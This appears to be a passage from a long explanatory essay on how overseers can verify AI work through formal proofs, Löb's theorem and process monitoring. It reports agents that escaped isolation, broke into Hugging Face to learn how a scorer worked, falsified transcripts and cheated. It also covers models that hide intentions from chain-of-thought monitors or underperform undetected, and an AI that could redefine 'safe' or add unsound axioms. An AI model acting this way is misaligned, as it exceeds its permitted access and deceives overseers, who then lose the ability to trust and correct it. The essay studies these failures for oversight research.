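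Human psychology is even harder to specify formally. The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which answers Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, presents Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to use AI systems that people can't safely talk to because the systems might exploit human psychology. A reader asked how anyone could write a cautious mathematical model of human psychology, or specify that an AI doesn't exploit it. The reader added that if the answer is to give such AIs only tasks with formally checkable results, supporters should estimate how much economically valuable work that leaves.

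Supporters didn't promise major demonstrations in the programme's first year. Some planned to work on concepts first and then use AI systems that could formalize mathematics and write software. Those systems were available by late 2026, which helps with the verifier. But the best-known AI-generated proofs of 2026 are about mathematics and software, and none contains a model of a body or a mind. The approach looks most practical where engineers already have a good model, as they may for a heater, and least practical for the dangers Dickson has in mind.

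### Research that people have to judge

An overseer also needs to know about AI systems themselves. Alignment research is the study of how to make these systems act as people intend. Carlsmith, who wants to automate it, sorts it by how people can evaluate the results. The easiest results to evaluate are proofs, which a machine can check, and improvements in a score that people have agreed on. Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate, but he thinks people have a good record of judging it. The hardest is what he calls conceptual research, where neither proofs nor experiments help much and people can only think about whether an argument is right.

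This order depends on how people can test a result. Even a result that took great imagination to find can be easy to test. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. He hopes AI systems can first do a lot of the experimental work on alignment, including finding better ways to evaluate research, and that this will make the conceptual work safer to automate.

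One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that experiments depend on concepts more than this plan allows. The reader had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both numbers. The reader suggested that one experiment hadn't measured what the researchers thought, because the chemical can leave the gap between two cells well before any cell reabsorbs it. Carlsmith replied that if an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it.

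The reader was more worried about mistakes that the AI doesn't mention. People can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a paper, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have nothing to check. "Yes" and "no" answers in NP differ in a similar way, but no interactive proof can help here because nobody has defined mathematically what it means for a paper to be missing something.

### Adding up the evidence

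In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a company that uses each generation of AI to study the next and finally has to estimate the probability that the new model isn't scheming. Some of the steps are what they call crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, where experts agree on what counts as success. Others are fuzzy, meaning they have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. But people may make systematic mistakes on others, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

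An AI's mistakes in research may be harder to catch than a person's, for three reasons. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as storing a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`, where the model under test could read the name. And it can produce more research than reviewers have time to read carefully.

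Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results incorrectly. Suppose ten studies test a new model for scheming, and the overseer starts at even odds. Each study gives a reassuring result with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is scheming, and all ten results are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the evidence favours safety by 2¹⁰ to 1, and the overseer should be 99.9 percent confident that the model is safe.

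Now suppose all ten use the same method, and there is a 10 percent chance that the method can't detect scheming at all, so that a scheming model would do as well on it as a safe one. The odds in favour of safety are then

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1024) ≈ 9.9 to 1,

which is about 91 percent. The chance that the model is scheming has gone from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, although nobody made a mistake in any of the studies. Another hundred studies with the same method would hardly change it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these hidden connections, because the AIs doing it share their training and often their weights.

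Theorems are much easier to combine. Once a kernel has accepted proofs of A and of B, anyone can prove "A and B" in one more step, without estimating how A and B are related. The overseer has to consider the risk of a flaw in the checker or axioms only once, because both proofs rely on the same ones.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgment because later experiments exposed it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company that wrongly concludes its AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. They think AIs must therefore learn to do the fuzzy tasks well the first time, either by practising on easier tasks or by breaking hard judgments into easier ones. They also think nobody yet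 knows how to make either method reliable.

The argument shows how such a failure could happen but doesn't establish how often it will. It is strongest for the final estimate of whether a model is safe, which depends on all the other work. An overseer could still rely on AI for many of the well-defined tasks leading up to that estimate.

### Research with a score

Two studies from 2026 tested how well AI systems do research that doesn't produce a theorem or proof. In the first, people could at least measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train smaller models out of ten bad habits, including deception, flattery and making up facts. They chose problems with public tests partly because of the dangers that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

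For each habit, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests whose questions the agents never saw. For each test it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

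(score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't make up for failing one test by doing well on the others. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third gives an ordinary average of 53 percent but a geometric mean of zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

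For all ten habits, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on another test that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better than no treatment in almost all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over well when the agents had only one test to optimize. Using several different tests seems to leave fewer gaps to exploit, much as the extra conditions did for the sorting routine.

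Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of the habits. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

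In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been optimizing for those conversations, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on hidden tests.

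A theorem would have to hold for every conversation, but these tests sample only some. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are a proxy for how a model behaves in real use, and that their methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They also used one AI monitor to read the agents' code before each run and another to search the agents' records afterward, which found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. The paper's title limits its claim to failures that people already know how to measure. The title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits that limit and is broader than the experiments support.

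### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents questions that had no such test. These were the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

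Both reviewers rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including long literature searches and hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests and never started again from a better one. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

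One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given unfamiliar data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A few failed attempts don't prove that every attempt must fail, and a proof checker would have rejected that inference. But nobody had stated the question formally, so a checker couldn't be used.

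The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues note that these results don't show whether the AI reviewer can recognize good research, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything can't help an overseer find good papers, even though it never approves a bad one.

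Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same problems, though this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

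Claude Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other. The most obvious difference is that in the first study a program scored every attempt, so the agents could learn within the hour whether an idea had worked. Chen and colleagues also reported the best of many short attempts at a narrow problem, while Kirgis and colleagues judged one long attempt at a broad one.

Kirgis and colleagues could get expert verdicts only because people had already spent months on the same questions. An overseer who gives an AI a new question, with no theorem to prove or score to raise, usually won't have a reviewer who has already worked on it.

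## Proofs an AI gives about itself or its successor

Before an AI builds its own replacement, people could ask it to prove that the replacement will be safe. They could also ask it to prove that its own proofs are reliable in general. But logic limits what any prover, however capable, can prove about itself.

### A program that rewrites itself

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an AI that may change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is worth making. The machine starts with one routine for acting in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the starting program and whatever people know about the environment. They also define a utility function, such as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates programs that would rewrite the machine, each with an attempted proof.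 The machine runs one of these programs when the searcher finds a valid proof that running it now gives more utility than leaving the code alone.

This condition is stricter than it looks, because a machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose the current routine would earn a reward of 100 and a rewrite would earn 110, but further searching would lead to a rewrite that earns 120, after accounting for the resources the search uses. The required theorem, that making the first rewrite now is better than continuing to search, is then false, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, given its axioms, resources and search method.

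The machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, who thinks that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But people change programs without proofs all the time, and so do today's self-improving AI systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems are moving from prototypes into deployed use. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent coding agents that edit their own code favour changes that raise their scores on software engineering benchmarks.

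A rewrite that improves the proof searcher is especially hard to justify. Suppose a new version of the machine differs from the old one only in searching twice as fast. It will find proofs that the old version would never have reached, and it will rewrite itself because of them. To prove that this will turn out well, the old version would apparently need to establish that whatever its axioms prove is true. The natural argument for the faster version fails, but there may be another way to justify the rewrite, so a Gödel machine may still be able to improve its proof searcher.

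### What a theory can't prove about itself

Let *T* be a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules like those a kernel applies. Assume that *T* contains basic arithmetic and that a program can check proofs in *T*. Since proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, *T* can express the claim "*T* proves *P*" for any statement *P* in its language. Logicians write this claim as □*P*, and they write *T* ⊢ *P* when *T* actually proves *P*.

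Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

if *T* ⊬ False, then *T* ⊬ ¬□False.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns soundness, the claim that what *T* proves is true. *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it already proves *P*:

if *T* ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then *T* ⊢ *P*.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add "not *P*" to *T* as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* doesn't prove *P*. But *T* fails to prove *P* exactly when adding "not *P*" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. "Not *P*" therefore contradicts the axioms of *T*, so *T* proves *P*. Conversely, Gödel's theorem is the special case of Löb's in which *P* is False.

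These theorems affect how an overseer should interpret an AI's proof that its own proofs are reliable. Suppose an AI supplied a Lean proof, using only the standard axioms, that Lean's own logic is consistent. If the kernel accepted the proof and the formal statement correctly expressed consistency, the overseer should conclude that either the kernel has a bug or the logic is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

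### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI reasons in *T* and wants to approve a successor that takes an action only after finding a proof in *T* that the action is safe. *S*(*b*) means "action *b* is safe".

1. If the successor takes action *b*, then it has found a proof of *S*(*b*), so □*S*(*b*) is true.
2. The AI can't read proofs that its successor hasn't found yet. To conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe, it needs □*S*(*b*) → *S*(*b*) for every action *b*.
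3. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves □*S*(*b*) → *S*(*b*) only if it already proves *S*(*b*).
4. If the AI could prove what it needs for every action, *T* would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

Suppose *T* proves that cutting off a hospital's power is unsafe. To rule out cutting the power, the AI would have to show that *T* contains no proof that doing so is safe. An inconsistent theory would contain such a proof, so showing that *T* has none amounts to proving that *T* is consistent. The AI may be unable to prove this even if it has no reason to doubt its axioms.

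Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They study AIs that approve building very similar AIs with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *A simple model of the loebstacle* presents the obstacle as a game in which each AI in a series can quit, explode, or continue and leave the next decision to its successor. Ideally they would all continue. Each AI searches for a proof in a standard theory of arithmetic that some action is worth at least a given amount, trying the largest amounts first. If the next AI will start by looking for a proof that exploding is worth a lot, the current AI can't show that this search will fail, even though it will if arithmetic is consistent. The current AI therefore can't prove that continuing is better than quitting.

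The obstacle affects only successors whose safety depends on the reliability of their proofs. An AI could prove in the usual way that a successor with a fixed rule never switches on a heater above 95 degrees, because that theorem is about the rule. It could also predict exactly what a simple successor will do and check each action. In *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes, Fallenstein and Soares consider such prediction unrealistic for a more capable successor, because an AI that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The AI therefore has to reason about a more capable successor in general terms, and to do that it needs to trust the successor's proofs.

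Limiting the length of the successor's proofs removes the strict impossibility, because the AI could in principle go through every proof up to that length, but it would then have done the successor's work in advance.

### Partial escapes and what they cost

The simplest way around the problem is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with the added assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in *T*₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in *T*₂, because *T*₃ includes the assumption that whatever *T*₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀, and the series ends there. Yudkowsky compares the strength of the axioms to a telomere, the end of a chromosome, which gets shorter each time a cell divides. Starting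 with a stronger theory allows more generations but not an unlimited number.

Another device, called parametric polymorphism, keeps the same axioms in every generation. It adds a symbol *κ* for an unspecified whole number. If *κ* is greater than 0 and the theory proves a claim about *κ*, an AI may conclude that the claim holds for *κ* − 1. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is about a smaller number than the proved claim. An AI can now prove that things will stay safe for *κ* steps by handling one step itself and relying on its successor for the other *κ* − 1. But *κ* is finite, so the AI never proves that things will stay safe forever.

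Researchers have also considered an endless series of theories, each of which assumes that whatever the next one proves is true, so that no generation has to be the last. Such unlimited trust leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button. It can leave the job to its successor, confident that the successor will get it done, but every successor can reason the same way. Nobody then ever presses the button, although each AI believed that somebody would. Researchers found ways around both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, but *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, an account of a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory".

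MIRI acknowledges that real AIs are unlikely to base all their behaviour on formal proofs. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation in *Understanding Trust*. They study AIs that choose the response with the best expected outcome according to the beliefs they held before observing anything, and ask when such an AI would have no reason to modify itself.

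They get a simple result for an AI that chooses all its responses at once, but admit it is unsatisfying because such an AI never has to trust a later decision. An AI that chooses each response separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an AI chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it may choose red both times and get $5 instead of $10.

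Demski and colleagues prove that an AI of this kind never strictly prefers to modify itself if success depends only on its outward behaviour and it avoids such traps. They call the second condition "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming the self-trust they wanted to explain, and they then look for a weaker one. A stable AI is also not necessarily safe, since a dangerous AI could be just as content to leave itself and its successors unchanged.

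### Why a human overseer is in a different position

An overseer who checks an AI's proof doesn't need *T* to prove its own soundness, because the overseer assumes from outside *T* that its axioms are sound. When the kernel accepts a proof of *P*, the overseer learns □*P*, and the assumption gives □*P* → *P*. Like the AI at the top of the descending series, the overseer has one more assumption than the system being checked. Gödel's and Löb's theorems still apply to the overseer's own beliefs if someone writes them down as a theory, but checking an AI that uses only *T* doesn't require proving that larger theory sound.

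*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an AI could accept another reasoner's proofs on the same grounds as its own. Any reasoner that acts on a proof in a logic *T* must already believe, outside *T*, that *T* is sound, and this belief applies equally to proofs from anyone else. But writing this belief down produces a stronger theory, *T*′. The AI can now approve a successor that acts on proofs in *T*, but not one that acts on proofs in *T*′, so it still can't approve a successor that reasons the way it does. This is a serious problem for an AI that wants an equal as its successor, but it matters much less to people who are content to check every generation against the same fixed axioms.

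*A simple model of the loebstacle* mentions that Fallenstein and Soares use a design in which one part of an AI suggests actions and another verifies them. If people keep control of the verifier and its axioms stay fixed, they can replace the part that suggests actions as often as they like. Each new version submits its proofs to the same verifier, so the axioms don't get weaker from one generation to the next. People then need a theorem for each action they want to control, but no longer need one showing that the successor reasons well.

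Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, applies this arrangement to programs that modify themselves. A language model or a person proposes a change with a proof, and an independent gate decides whether to allow it. In one example, the program is an interpreter, which runs other programs. One proposed change makes the interpreter multiply numbers written together in brackets, an expression that previously had no meaning, so that 2, 3 and 4 give 24. The gate allows this because existing calculations keep their results. For example, 1 + 2 is still 3. The gate refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because nobody can prove that existing calculations would be unaffected.

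### When the AI controls the axioms, the checker or the definition of "safe"

The overseer's advantage of being outside the system disappears if the AI can change what the overseer relies on. For example, an AI that chooses its own axioms might add one saying that everything the theory proves, including with this axiom, is true. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory then proves every statement, including "my successor is safe". The overseer could see the new axiom in the list, but would have to recognize the problem even though the axiom sounds harmless. An axiom saying only that everything the original theory proves is true would be reasonable if that theory is sound.

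Amin's work comes with a small demonstration, *climber*, that lets a language model propose new axioms. An outside gate admits them only if Lean verifies a proof that they are true. The starting theory is a weak logic of "if … then" statements that can't prove Peirce's law, ((*p* → *q*) → *p*) → *p*. Lean can confirm that the law is true in ordinary logic, so the gate admits it. Another step adds the axiom that whatever the starting theory proves is true, and the enlarged theory then proves that the starting theory is consistent.

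Lean also verifies that the starting theory couldn't have proved its own consistency. The reason is simpler than Gödel's: this theory has no rules for reasoning about provability. The enlarged theory has no symbol for its own provability, so it can't yet express its own consistency. The demonstration still shows how people could let an AI strengthen its axioms without taking on more risk than they already accept from Lean, though the AI could never prove more than Lean can.

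If the AI writes a new checker, the overseer can ask for a proof that it follows the same rules as the old one, as developers have done for verified kernels. The overseer can then run that proof through the old checker. Running it through the new one would be pointless, because a checker that accepts every file would also accept a proof of its own correctness. Amin allows a gate's rules to change, but only through another gate one level up. The top gate has no gate above it, so people have to decide for themselves whether to trust it.

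An AI that defines "safe" could prove its successor safe without tampering with the axioms or the checker. It could define a safe action as one the successor has approved, which avoids the hard work of describing harm to people. If the successor acts only on what it has approved, there is a short, valid proof that it takes only safe actions, even if those actions harm people.

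## What inspecting the process adds, and how far it can be trusted

A proof contains no record of the attempts that failed. Their absence doesn't weaken the theorem, but in an experiment, failed attempts change what the result means. Suppose an AI tests a training method 20 times, each time on fresh data, and the test is one that a useless method passes only 5 percent of the time. If the method is in fact useless, the chance of at least one pass is

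1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The AI could run 20 tests of a method and selectively report one pass without making a false statement. Suppose a working method would pass each test with probability 0.8, and a useless one with probability 0.05. A pass in a single planned test then favours the method by 0.8/0.05, or 16 to 1, which takes someone from even odds to 94 percent confidence that it works. If the AI ran 20 tests and reported only that it had a pass, the ratio is about 1/0.64, or 1.6 to 1, because a useless method has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. Confidence should then be 61 percent. The full record would nearly settle the matter, because a working method should pass about 16 of the 20 tests and a useless one about 1.

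An overseer who knows that there were 20 tests can apply a stricter threshold to each. Lowering it from 5 percent to 0.25 percent brings the chance of any false pass back to about 5 percent. The overseer can also run a new test after the search has ended, as Anthropic's researchers did when they tried their agents' best training methods on a test the agents didn't know about. That works even if nobody counted the attempts. But some experiments are too expensive to repeat, and then the overseer needs a record of the attempts.

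An account the AI writes afterwards is a poor substitute for its original reasoning. OpenAI published ten proofs in August 2026 along with a document in which the model "reconstructs how the proof came together", but Willison notes that the reasoning behind it remained unpublished. Such an account may help mathematicians understand a proof, but an overseer can't use it to find out what the model left out.

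### Agents that wanted to know how they would be scored

A proof also doesn't show what else the AI did while searching for it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to read the agents' messages and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

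OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that shows it got in. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

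Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't just submit the flags, because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer they imagined, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

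OpenAI could have learned none of this from a correct flag. A program can check a flag instantly, as it can a certificate, but a correct flag shows only that the agent has the data. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agent could exploit the weakness, so it needed to know how the agent got the data. Proof checking doesn't have this particular problem, since a theorem is true however the prover found the proof.

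The transcripts also pointed to a different motive for the break-in than the one first reported. The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's first report, said the agents broke in to steal solutions. If METR is right that the agents cared more about the scorer, locking away the solutions would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

A prover whose only training reward comes from passing a proof checker is in a similar position. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) warns that if such models break the checker, "we would not be notified."

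One proposed way to detect bugs in the checker is to include theorems known to be false in the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a bug. The trainers could also include both a statement and its negation, and watch for proofs of both. Neither test requires inspecting the model's reasoning. But if the trainers discard every model that fails these tests, they may be left with models that cheat only where the tests can't detect it. In the same discussion, Jason Rute adds that a language model may not attempt a proof of something obviously false. He also mentions a case in which DeepSeek's prover exploited a flaw in its checking. Nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether it had mistaken the faulty step for a legitimate one. An overseer can reject the proof without knowing this, but would want to know before trusting the model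 with other work.

The comparison between the hackers and a prover has limits, because OpenAI had asked the ExploitGym agents to hack something and a prover in a sealed sandbox has little to attack except the checker. But the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes could run code and exchange messages for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of its whole course of action.

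### What the investigation cost, and what it could miss

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Nearly all the material came from a single week. The investigators couldn't read it all themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

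GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, it overlooked a large amount of data for one graph and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless description. The AI that wrote this up didn't make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI to review the case, it suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh, because the agent had approval from the other agents. The investigators saw no evidence that their AI analysts lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

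The records were not wholly reliable, because agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They thought they were unlikely to have missed a far more ambitious falsification, though they couldn't rule it out. Where the agents wrote about altering transcripts, their stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and they showed no sign of trying to disguise their written reasoning. Disguised reasoning would have made the investigation much harder.

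METR's investigation also depended on OpenAI, which set the dates the investigators could study, supplied the transcripts and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check on OpenAI's Lean files, but outsiders need OpenAI's permission to repeat the investigation.

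### Rewarding correct steps

Trainers can reward a model for correct steps instead of inspecting its reasoning afterwards. *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared this with rewarding correct answers, using school-level problems. Both methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers. But ensuring that right answers also came with right reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model (a program that scores a model's output) that had learned to imitate such feedback. The researchers reduced wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent, and faulty reasoning among the right answers from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

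Lightman and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied harder competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps as right or wrong. One reward model was trained on these labels and another only on final answers. Each then picked the best of 1,860 attempted solutions to each of 500 problems. The model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, against 72.4 percent for the one trained on answers. Taking the most common answer was right 69.6 percent of the time. The comparison between the two models was not entirely fair, because they were trained on different sets of solutions, but smaller and better-controlled experiments also favoured step labels.

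Both studies measured mathematical accuracy, and neither tested whether a model would cheat. Uesato and colleagues counted correct answers that were reached through wrong steps. A formal proof can't have this fault, because a kernel that works correctly rejects a proof if any step is wrong, even if the conclusion is true.

Developers of later reasoning models mostly went back to rewarding outcomes. In January 2025 DeepSeek listed reward models for individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts for its R1 model. It had trouble defining a step and judging whether one was correct, and it found that a learned reward model was prone to reward hacking. In 2022 Ought had noted the same pattern in computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end replaced earlier structured ones.

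There is another reason not to reward the reasoning text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reported that penalizing a model for writing about its intention to cheat could teach it to keep cheating without writing about it. An overseer who wants to use the text as evidence therefore has to be careful about training on it.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

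Even without such training, a chain of thought can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, and so had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

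An incomplete account of an AI's reasoning can still expose misconduct. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, which a correct answer or a valid proof could not have shown. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

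The evidence from 2026 supports that description. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It also measures how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that in March GPT-5.4 Thinking was bad at this, which OpenAI found encouraging. By September, according to Forkast, the score had risen from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This rise is bad for an overseer who relies on the text, though Forkast describes it as an improvement.

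OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published as Astra's release began, acknowledges that the model's monitorability has decreased. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes escaped notice in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

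Most of these findings come from tests in which people instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they concern what the model can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on two things:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share that the monitor detects.

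If a monitor's detection rate fell from 80 to 40 percent while misbehaviour stayed the same, the number of flags would also halve. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so a lower detection rate may not explain the drop in flags, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor.

Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to press reports, Astra is a looped Transformer, a design that repeatedly passes information through the same layers of the network. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less alarmed about Astra itself than about the possibility that other companies might take the design further, leaving people unable to follow any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard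 for keeping reasoning monitorable.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computation inside a model, could help when the text is missing or misleading. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1, instead of the computation it had used.

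That study also shows why an overseer can't yet replace the transcripts with a complete account of the computation. The method captured only a fraction of what the model did, even on short prompts, and people needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. OpenAI uses a less demanding technique on a large scale. Its monitors include classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These classifiers can flag activity that their developers have trained them to recognize, but they can't rule out a harmful aim that the developers haven't thought of.

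### How the two checks compare

| | Checking the proof | Inspecting the process |
|---|---|---|
| Errors it can catch | Invalid steps in the argument | Misread questions, unreported failures, cheating, misconduct |
| Errors it can miss | A wrong statement, a bug in the checker, anything the theorem doesn't cover | Anything absent from the records or too subtle for the reviewer |
| Cost to the overseer | Reviewing the statement, then usually minutes or hours of computing | Reading, or paying an AI to read, what the system did |
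| Effect of more capable systems | More theorems become provable, but attacks on the checker improve | There is more to read, and it may reveal less |

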